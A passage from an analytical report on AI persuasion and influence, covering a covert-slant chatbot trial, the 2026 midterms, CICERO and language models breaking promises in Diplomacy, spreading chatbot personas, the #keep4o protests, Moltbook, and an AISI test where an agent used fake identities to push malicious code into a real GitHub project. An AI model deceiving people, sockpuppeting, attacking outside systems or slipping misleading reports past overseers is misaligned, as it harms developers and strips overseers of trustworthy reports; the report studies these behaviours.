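Timing may also matter. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, whereas someone in the covert group might have last heard the argument weeks before. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, about twice the overall figure. People created these openings themselves, so this is weak evidence, but it fits how quickly the effects faded in the British experiments. Because the covert effect was so small, the researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later,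 so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect would have lasted.

The covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and slightly more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that a company using covert persuasion would lose customers. But the group trusted the assistant about as much as everyone else did, and after eight weeks they had sent it about as many messages, although they were also earning $4 for each week in which they had ten conversations.

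The researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild and did not train the model to be persuasive, though such training can make a model much more persuasive. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. The trial is therefore good evidence about a chatbot that slips political remarks into other conversations, but it doesn't show that a more determined company would have as little effect.

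### The 2026 midterms

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for AI influence in the American midterms of November 2026 and found none. That influence ought to be visible if AI systems out-argue champion debaters and every campaign can rent one.

His first piece of evidence is that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. He attributes about 90% of this spending to Republicans, who lost heavily. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the same total, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, but attributes about 90% of the ads, rather than of the spending, to Republicans. Javaid (2026) also concludes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads failed. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes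 (fabricated videos of real people), won his Senate race in Texas.

Republicans might have lost by even more without the ads, so the result alone doesn't show that the ads had no effect. More importantly, most of the ads were listed because of how their images were made. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified them through news reports, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI imagery. An AI-generated video is a one-way message, whereas the AI systems in the experiments did best in conversation, so the failure of these ads is poor evidence about what a chatbot can do when someone is talking to it.

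Tadepalli considers the polls his most compelling evidence. If AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, he argues, Republicans should have done better than their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, finds an average miss of 3.5 points in the same direction but attributes most of it to pollsters' guesses about who would vote. Among people who said they would definitely vote, his own September and October polls had Democrats ahead by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. If the polls were wrong mainly about turnout, their error is weak evidence about whether anything changed people's minds. Comparing polls with results could also miss an AI campaign that changed minds before the final weeks, because the polls would already include its effect.

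Chatbots that text voters are a closer match to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that give a language model approved material and let it hold thousands of conversations a day. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

Other response rates are similar. In a Wisconsin court race, an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million voters and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political puts the rate at 5 to 10%. But the firm's totals of 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations come to about one conversation per hundred texts. Both rates could be true if the firm texted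 each person several times.

Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7% of them reply, and 15% of those stay for a long conversation. That leaves about 2,550 people. If the conversation changed the votes of one in five, roughly the effect of the open conversation about basic income, the campaign would gain about 500 votes. The real number would probably be much lower, since people hold firmer views about parties than about basic income. Five hundred votes can decide a very close race but would be too few to notice in national results.

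The low response rates may have more to do with texting than with AI. Political texts in general raise turnout only slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. A campaign would have to randomly assign voters to chatbots or human volunteers to find out whether the chatbots do worse.

The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That is a saving of 25% to 52%, even though a chatbot can argue with thousands of people at once for almost nothing.

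Some voters ask chatbots for advice without anyone having to win their attention first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who asked Anthropic's Claude how best to stop the Republican candidate for mayor, and was told to vote for the incumbent rather than another challenger. Such requests are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures from late September 2026 showing that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude, and conversations about elections or voting about 0.5%.

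### Influence operations and missing evidence

Governments and their contractors have fewer scruples than most campaigns, but this does not seem to have brought them better results. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. By Tadepalli's account, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation reaches real audiences. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

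This fits the idea that attention is the main obstacle, but the sample is small, and the models of 2024 were weaker than today's. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, so its list would leave out any that quietly persuaded people or ran on a model downloaded from somewhere else. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but he offers no measurement.

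PolitiFact found that the expected flood of AI misinformation in the 2024 American election never arrived. People who wanted to mislead voters instead used false text posts and old pictures taken out of context. If such simple methods already work, more persuasive arguments from AI may add little.

Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* warns that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not come to light until 2027 or later. In 2016, Donald Trump's campaign publicly dismissed data-driven methods while relying heavily on digital advertising. Tadepalli's flat "no" on whether laboratory persuasion carries over to the real world is therefore too strong. His evidence makes a large, general effect on voters unlikely, but it could easily miss an effect that is small or limited to a few people.

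### A covert trial on Reddit

AI persuasion seems to have worked outside the laboratory on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Researchers at the University of Zurich had GPT-4o argue there through anonymous accounts, without telling people they were arguing with an AI. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. The same model had reached only about the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test where contractors rated written arguments in the style of the forum.

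The trial was a serious ethical failure. The accounts used invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor and the victim of a serious crime, to make their arguments more convincing. The people who answered them had not agreed to be in an experiment, and some may have shared painful experiences with what they thought was another person. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

The result is also weaker than "98th percentile" suggests. Forum users award a mark to a comment that has changed their view, even slightly. Giving one takes little effort, and a mark does not show whether the new view lasted. Most users rarely earn any, so an account can rank very high while failing in most attempts. The comparison group was also whoever happened to be posting, rather than people randomly assigned to argue the same cases.

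Linch calls the study unethical and unfair but considers it more realistic for that reason, since anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would lie too. That is a reasonable point about the tactics, but the audience was much less realistic. Its members had asked to hear the other side and, like participants in laboratory experiments, had already given the AI their attention.

### Why the effect shrinks

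Linch rates AI persuasion outside the laboratory low, between the median person and the median professional, mainly because it seems to have had little reach or impact. Linch gives this overall impression more weight than the experiments. The estimate also covers skills that the experiments did not test, such as mass persuasion, building relationships and inventing new ideologies.

This estimate combines ability with opportunity. A superb canvasser whom nobody lets in would also have no visible impact. The argument from human precedent needs to keep ability and opportunity separate because they correspond to different premises. Evidence that AI systems argue badly outside the laboratory would weaken the ability premise. If they argue well but few people listen, that would weaken the access premise, though this problem may not arise for a system with a captive audience.

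Several writers favour the second explanation. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the hard part. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that it would be very hard to get people even to engage with persuasive chatbots outside experiments. The texting figures support this view, as does the basic income trial, though the shortage of conversations explained only part of the gap in that trial.

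Tadepalli suggests that people who volunteer for experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly. Weak opinions may partly explain why AI moves people further on obscure policies than on famous politicians. But they can't explain the tenfold gap in the basic income trial, because Velez and colleagues drew both groups from the same volunteers and asked them about the same policy. The covert effect was also no larger among people who started with milder views.

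Distrust probably matters more for advertisements than for assistants. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study by a political consultants' foundation in which voters distrusted a video significantly more when it carried an AI disclaimer, whether the video was real or fake. In the basic income trial, by contrast, trust in the assistant rose during the practice weeks and stayed about the same in the covert group as in the other groups.

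Rival messages are another likely cause. In an election, the other side disputes a campaign's arguments, and voters hear more objections from friends and the news. Laboratory participants usually rate their opinions before anyone can reply. Rival messages are less likely to explain the weak covert effect on basic income, because American politicians seldom discuss that policy.

The people using AI to persuade may also not have tried very hard yet. Javaid reports that Republican strategists say campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads and have much left to try. Operations that reply to their own posts could probably do better too. If inexperience explains much of the gap, it should narrow as campaigns improve. Practice will help less with the shortage of attention, because every campaign competes for the same voters' time.

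### People who have to read

A voter can delete a chatbot's message, but an overseer is supposed to read what the system writes. If voters are protected by ignoring messages, overseers have much less of that protection, and laboratory experiments may be a better guide to oversight than election campaigns. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested overseers.

Oversight resembles the laboratory in other ways too. The system can write at length about a subject on which it has more information than the reader. An overseer may also decide within minutes of reading, so an effect that fades within a month can still change the decision. For example, someone who approves the deletion of a company's backups at noon may begin to doubt the decision that evening, after the backups are gone.

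A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation than their main trial. During the practice weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some participants, the assistant had hidden instructions to present social media favourably, while others got a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is five times the covert effect on basic income, but about half that of the open conversation. The comparison is rough because measures and topics differed, but it suggests that a hidden slant works considerably better when the participants' task guarantees that the subject will come up.

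A voter who ignores a message keeps the same opinion, but an overseer who stops paying attention is not necessarily safe. An overseer with hundreds of requests to get through may skim the reports and approve them all, which lets the system act without persuading anyone. Inattention protects the overseer only if no request goes ahead until someone has carefully considered and approved it.

Overseers would probably resist persuasion better than survey participants. They can be trained in the ways a report might mislead them, and their job includes looking for faults. They may also be blamed for what they approve, which gives them a reason to be careful. They can check a claim against logs or test results instead of relying on the system's account. Even the mild slant in the basic income trial made users a little more suspicious, and an overseer who notices something similar can investigate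 instead of just feeling less inclined to recommend the product.

How much this helps depends on whether overseers have the time and information to do it. An overseer who knows the system's work well and checks a few important decisions a day has most of these advantages, but one who has to approve a change every two minutes, in a field where they have less expertise than the system, is closer to the survey participant. Gatekeepers outside the company fall in between. Officials can ignore unsolicited messages, but reading applications is part of their job, just as reading proposed changes is part of a software maintainer's. AI agents have already tried to pressure some gatekeepers.

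Several overseers help most when they judge independently. Suppose a misleading report persuades one reviewer in five. If three reviewers must all approve it and their errors are unrelated, it gets through 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%. If all three read the same report and have the same gaps in their knowledge, the figure could stay close to 20%. Even at 0.8%, a system that submitted a hundred such reports would have about a 55% chance of getting at least one through, unless the reviewers who caught the first few also took action against the system.

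## Coalitions and followings: games, agent networks and user communities

To get a report past three reviewers, a system has to persuade three people who may never speak to one another. Cortés, by contrast, needed allies who would fight together for months, and the founder of a movement needs followers who recruit more followers. Persuasion experiments don't test whether a system can hold an alliance together or build a following. The best evidence about alliances comes from games, where researchers can record each promise and check who kept it. The evidence about followings comes from groups that have formed around AI systems in public.

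### Diplomacy and CICERO

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for cities. There are no dice. An army usually needs support from another army, often a rival's, to take a defended city, so players spend much of the game making private deals. They then write down their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. The rules do not enforce promises, so a player who has agreed to support a neighbour's attack may invade the neighbour instead.

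In 2022 Meta built CICERO, the first AI system to play Diplomacy at a human level. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes how it combined a language model with a separate planning engine. The engine used the board and the conversations so far to predict what the other players would do, then looked for moves that would help both CICERO and a possible partner. The language model turned the plan into messages. According to Meta, CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know it was an AI. It scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

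Meta presented honesty as one of CICERO's tactics. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this with examples from the game records. In one, CICERO made a commitment it never intended to keep. In another, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, it explained its absence to a human player with a story about a girlfriend.

CICERO made a new plan at each point in the game, so it could break a promise that had matched its plan at the time. The claim about a girlfriend looks more like an imitation of how people chat during online games than strategy, although the survey suggests that it may have made CICERO seem more trustworthy. The commitment that CICERO never planned to keep is the most serious of these examples, because Meta had tried to build an honest player.

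But CICERO doesn't seem to have been a good liar. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen more games between CICERO and people, with over 200 hours of human play. CICERO consistently beat them through strategy but remained weak at deception and persuasion. Its victories are poor evidence that an AI system can build coalitions, because a player with excellent tactics can win with mediocre diplomacy.

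### Alliances among language models

CICERO needed special training, but newer language models can play Diplomacy without any. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better. OpenAI's o3 kept unusually good relations with the other players even as its army grew, but this may have held it back. It beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when negotiation was turned off, but by only 0.65 points when it was on, a lead that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that o3 became reluctant to take territory from friendly players.

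Duffy and colleagues also had GPT-4o identify promises and check whether the player kept them in its next set of moves. The four models they tracked broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. The models broke 66% to 76% of promises to support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of those to stay neutral. The researchers see this as a sign that the models understood which promises would disadvantage them most. Some of the broken promises may reflect incompetence, because models often got support orders wrong and failures to act counted as betrayals.

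In a separate experiment, a model playing Turkey had one round of messages to win over six powers that all considered it an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. The same small model played all six enemies, so the result is better evidence of that model's weaknesses than of how to win over a hostile alliance of people.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which talking matters more. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. They can see only the territories they hold or border, and can make private, non-binding deals. Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with only AI players, drawn from a pool of six models, and tested the strongest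 one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, separately.

| | People | Pool of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops to a rival, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations in which the player sent a deceptive message | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

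People bargained harder than the models and gave away much less. They kept their word less often than Gemini, though the difference between people and the pool could be due to chance. Gemini won about as often as people did, even though it gave away more. The researchers identified deception from the models' written reasoning, so they have no deception figure for people.

In this game, unlike Diplomacy, players who can't negotiate do badly. The pool's win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3% when O'Neill and colleagues barred a model from negotiating, and to 16.7% when they told it to deal with only one opponent. It rose to 32.7% when they told the model to deceive others where necessary. As with persuasiveness, testing only the model's default behaviour would have understated what it could do.

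AI systems have also beaten people at Avalon, a game in which loyal players try to work out which of their companions are secretly traitors. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, report a 67% win rate against human players. The language model handled the conversation and, as in CICERO, had help from a separate component, in this case a probabilistic model that estimated which players were likely to be traitors. This makes it harder to credit the wins to the language model, but anyone facing the system still faces the combined abilities of both models.

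These results are good evidence that AI systems can make and break short alliances about as well as amateurs. But as in the persuasion experiments, the researchers supplied the goal and the audience. Someone building a real coalition also has to give partners a reason to stay when there is no final turn. Larger simulations remove some of these limits. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) mentions AgentSociety, which simulated more than 10,000 agents and five million interactions. But the followers in such a simulation are also AI systems, so a movement that spread there might not spread among people.

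### Rallying to an AI

An AI system attracts a following when people act on its behalf because they value it or believe in it. To found and steer a movement, it would also have to set an aim, direct people towards that aim and change course when something fails. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor founded a movement and partly steered it through text alone. AI systems have attracted followings several times, but there is no well-documented case of one founding and steering a movement.

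The best-known early follower was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's chatbot LaMDA for hateful language. In 2022 he became convinced that it was sentient. He took his case to managers, invited a lawyer to talk to LaMDA (at its request, he said) and in June published a conversation with it. Google said its own review did not support his claims. It put him on leave and dismissed him in July. The affair drew worldwide attention but did not change LaMDA's situation.

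The request for a lawyer is the closest thing to a sign of planning in this story, but it is doubtful evidence. Lemoine had assembled the published conversation from several sessions. In it he told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. Language models often agree with such suggestions. Still, Lemoine was a kind of overseer, and neither his technical knowledge nor a job that involved looking for faults stopped him from taking the system's side.

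### Personas that spread

In early April 2025, many people began to report that ChatGPT had "awakened" and that they were now talking to a particular persona. Adele Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and described what followed in the post *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. Typically, a user introduced the persona online and then posted more and more text that it had written. Many users set up forums or websites, campaigned for AI rights, or wrote manifestos about "the Spiral", a quasi-religious symbol of AI unity and consciousness. They also shared short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on the newer GPT-5.

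Lopez gives no estimate of how many people took part. The wave lasted a few months and began to fade in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind most of the cases. Some users had already lost faith when their persona told too blatant a lie. Lopez reports effects on individuals ranging from prevented suicides to psychosis and suicide, but the communities don't seem to have changed any company's or government's policy.

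It is unclear whether the users or the personas were leading. Lopez thinks the personas often started the projects, since many of the users had never shown any interest in such things. The themes were also strikingly similar among people who seemed to have arrived at them separately, and some users were upset to find "their" insights on other people's pages. But in the few full transcripts Lopez found, the user had often begun with someone else's prompt, designed to produce an awakening. Lopez considers whether the personas were preparing the ground for a more capable successor, but thinks the pattern most likely arose without a plan.

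The similar themes don't require a common plan either. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write messages that would spread from one AI agent to another. Most of the models they tried wrote about consciousness, persistence and resonance, whatever the message was supposed to promote. Models apparently associate these themes with spreading ideas, so thousands of separate conversations could produce similar manifestos.

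A commenter on Lopez's post objected that "parasitic" was the wrong word for what might be misguided altruism, because someone who believes that a sentient being is in trouble will naturally post messages on its behalf. Lopez replied that a parasite's host can feel happy about helping, and that many users were also motivated by an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. Both explanations are plausible, and in both, people posted the messages, ran the forums and copied text from one chatbot to another, while the personas supplied the words and some of the ideas.

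### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but users protested so strongly that it brought the model back within days. At the end of January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and it did so on 13 February despite an even larger protest.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, published between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages. Lopez puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so these accounts would be about one user in 30,000. Wu's count leaves out replies, deleted posts and anyone who protested elsewhere, but even a movement ten times as large would have been a tiny part of the customer base. The protest was also persistent, with new posts on 241 of the 243 days.

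Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. These shares are approximate because Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to sort the posts. In a smaller study of the first protest, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), 402 of 1,482 posts (27%) expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar. Other users complained that they had spent months building their work around GPT-4o and had lost it without warning.

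There is no sign that GPT-4o organised any of this. Some users may have asked it to help write their posts, but people chose the hashtag, circulated petitions and kept the campaign going. Users became attached to the model because of how it talked, which resulted from training rather than a plan to avoid retirement. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people too much.

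Even so, the first campaign kept the model available for about six more months. The delay matters for safety because withdrawing a model is one of the simplest things a developer can do if it turns out to be harmful. Wu notes that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its removal. This happened in August 2025, though the events of February 2026 show that a developer can still refuse users' demands.

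Lopez adds that later models will be able to learn from the episode. Accounts of the campaign are now in the public text that developers use to train their systems, so a future model that wanted to avoid retirement would already know that devoted users had once helped. We can only guess whether any model would act on this.

### Moltbook and its religion

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents, where people were welcome only to watch. Within days, agents there had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and begun inventing a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity." If the agents had done these things by themselves, Moltbook would be the best example so far of AI systems founding a movement.

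It was almost impossible to know how much of what agents posted on Moltbook came from people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts controlling the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. A security hole also let people post directly as any agent. Some of the agents' common phrases came from people too. For example, many posts used "my human", which appeared in the instructions the site gave every agent.

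Li tried to separate agents acting alone from those whose owners were prompting them. Most agents ran on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent acting alone should post at fairly regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between each agent's posts by their average. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take one, scores about 0.25, while one whose owner prompts it at irregular times scores much higher. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence.

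Crustafarianism began on 29 January with a post announcing that "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." The agent behind it posted at irregular intervals. None of the six trends that Li traced, including the manifestos and the secret language, started with an agent that clearly posted at regular intervals.

This is only indirect evidence, because an agent can post irregularly for technical reasons, and one that posts regularly may be following its owner's detailed instructions. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Agents under human control should have returned first, but Li's paper is inconsistent about whether they did. The security hole and the ratio of owners to agents are stronger grounds for doubt. The origin of the religion is therefore unknown, and it is at least as likely to have been a person's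 joke as an agent's own invention.

The religion caught on to some extent. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) grouped posts on Moltbook into 118 topics, several of which had religious vocabulary, such as "infinite context, eternal prompt, amen". But in Li's data Crustafarianism accounted for only 0.51% of content before the shutdown and 0.18% afterwards. Agents hardly formed relationships of any kind. When one commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20 to 30% in human social networks, so a religious group would find it hard to organise anything.

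Moltbook had its largest effects on people, and these did not require the agents to have planned anything. A cryptocurrency associated with the excitement rose by 1,800%, and Meta bought the site in March 2026, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026).

### Ideas that agents pass on

Papadopoulos and colleagues planted the ideas themselves, so there was no doubt about where they came from. In one experiment, six agents were assigned to work together on a software project, but the researchers had also given one of them a belief and told it to win over the others. The beliefs included a love of whales and the supremacy of AI over people. The researchers counted an agent as a convert only if it advocated the belief in its own memory file.

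Some agents converted. In one run, they abandoned their assignment and began building software to translate whale song. Harmful beliefs spread less easily than harmless ones, and several leading models rejected the harmful ones entirely. But with some models, agents that had accepted a harmful belief began to discuss how to convert or exclude those that had not. This looks like the beginning of a faction, although the agent that started it was following the researchers' instructions.

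The ideas also tended to change as agents passed them along a chain. One message about America's dominance turned into a remark about the operating system the agents were running on. Messages could survive many steps if agents copied them word for word, but a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not get purely conversational messages to spread on an imitation of Moltbook, and on the real site they found several attempts but no clear success.

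Founders of human movements also face drift, which they counter by writing scriptures, appointing deputies and expelling heretics. An AI system could do some of this more easily than a person, since it could talk to every follower itself and correct their mistakes. It would need to remember its aim between conversations and keep track of who was doing what. The chatbots in the persona communities show little sign of having done either.

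An AI system might also be dangerous because people rally around it, even if it doesn't steer them. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines a likeable chatbot, not necessarily a clever one, that attracts several talented people who would never otherwise have worked together. On their own initiative, they improve it, introduce it to politicians and discredit its critics. But the people most attached to current chatbots seem to the commenter to be mostly older women, rather than the young engineers and security experts who would be most useful for this. Another AI system also might not be able to take over an existing following, since many of the people who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted nothing to do with GPT-5.

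## Incidents in which AI agents put pressure on people

In the experiments and games described so far, researchers gave the AI system both its goal and its audience, but in July 2026 an agent in a British government test chose its own audience. It concluded that it needed a stranger's approval to finish a technical task, and invented people to help it get that approval.

### Thirty-four hours on GitHub

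The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI agents' hacking ability by having them break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 such runs, using seven models and two simulated networks. The agents had access to the open internet so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse to see what the models could do at their best.

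One agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Its instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended way into the network, and the approaches it was allowed to try failed. It then came to believe, wrongly, that a small open-source program called myNetwork was connected to the test, and tried to get malicious code into it. myNetwork was a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and its maintainer had nothing to do with AISI.

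The agent submitted the code under a false name and emailed the maintainer and another developer while posing as a person. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the submission and publicly warned that it contained malware. The agent denied this, changed the code to look harmless, and opened a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, who claimed to have checked the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it planned to make this look like independent feedback. The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

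Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2026). He had assumed he was arguing with a human hacker. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him check it, and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons". The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that it ended only because the agent reached its limit on how much text it could process, while it was still pressing the maintainers.

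Demir had no oversight or gatekeeping role. Nobody had asked him to review anything, and he happened to have time that week. AISI's own staff learned of the attempt on 28 July, when a general security alarm detected traffic leaving through an anonymity network. They stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

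The report lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Many of the 19 were part of the effort against myNetwork. Outside that effort, SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) mentions that an agent appealed to GitHub after the site suspended its account. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Agents on Moltbook seldom answered one another, but these agents shared a task, so they had some use for what the others left behind. According to OpenAI (2026), neither of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions was an attempt to persuade anyone.

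Other well-known incidents of 2026 were technical. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents spent several days in July hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. The Record reports AISI's view that neither this incident nor the break-ins Anthropic disclosed that month involved deceiving people.

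### Loopholes, training and dishonesty

AISI partly blames its own test because the task was hard, the faulty instructions sometimes made it look impossible, and nothing told the agents not to deceive people. After reading the prompt, security expert Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had broken no rules but had found loopholes in them, like a genie granting a badly worded wish. A commenter on the post adds that the instructions told agents not to give up if their first approach failed. According to OpenAI, the instructions also named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not say how the agents could use the internet.

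The wording of the instructions did leave a loophole, but that doesn't excuse much of Claude's behaviour. A company that hires someone to test its locks doesn't have to tell them not to deceive the neighbours. Anthropic's constitution for its models also says that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive", as Semafor points out. And the faulty instructions can't be the whole cause, because AISI saw unsanctioned behaviour even in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

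Anthropic's explanation changed over three months. Its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In October the company called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen such social engineering against real people in an earlier incident or internal test. Anthropic was then putting more weight on the model's character than the testers had in August. OpenAI, whose model had done much less, continued to attribute the behaviour to the combination of test settings and growing ability.

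Anthropic suspects that training is partly responsible. Developers train models on large numbers of practice tasks, and if some can be passed only by cheating, a model learns to cheat. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that it knew models could cheat on. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model attacked outside systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. None of the company's public models behaved as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not believe that cheating in training was the only cause.

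### Did the agent know?

How bad the deception was depends on whether the agent thought it was writing to real people. Its reasoning on this was inconsistent. It sometimes treated GitHub as part of the exercise, but at one point it concluded that "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine" and carried on, as Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports.

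AISI examined the agent's mistakes in a second report in October. The agent often gave incorrect reasons for thinking its target was simulated, but never for thinking it was real. An agent that was merely confused should sometimes err in the other direction, so AISI thinks the pattern could indicate motivated reasoning, though it cannot confirm this. The pattern could also have a more innocent explanation, because the agent knew it was taking part in an exercise, and anyone who starts from that assumption will tend to explain away signs of the real world.

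What a model writes about its beliefs is weak evidence of them. In July, Anthropic said that its models had broken into real companies because the models thought the companies were part of a simulation. Anthropic (2026) later withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. In one of those incidents, Mythos 5's insistence that it was in a simulation would have persuaded an automated monitor that no real harm was taking place, even though the model apparently did not write its reasoning to influence the monitor.

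Anthropic also replayed the myNetwork run many times from different points, without real internet access. From early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. The figure fell to 13% when the researchers inserted a remark into the model's earlier reasoning saying that real people could get hurt. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record made clear that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests the model had built up a kind of "momentum".

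If so, a person who questions an agent's plan at the start is much more likely to stop it than one who objects halfway through, as Demir did. But the first edit changed the model's own reasoning, while the second changed the evidence about its targets, so part of the contrast may come from models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written.

In the same replays, newer Anthropic models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. AISI is cautious about this apparent improvement because newer models more often mention that they may be in a test. AISI cannot tell whether they behave better because of their values or because they suspect they are being tested.

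### Simulated maintainers

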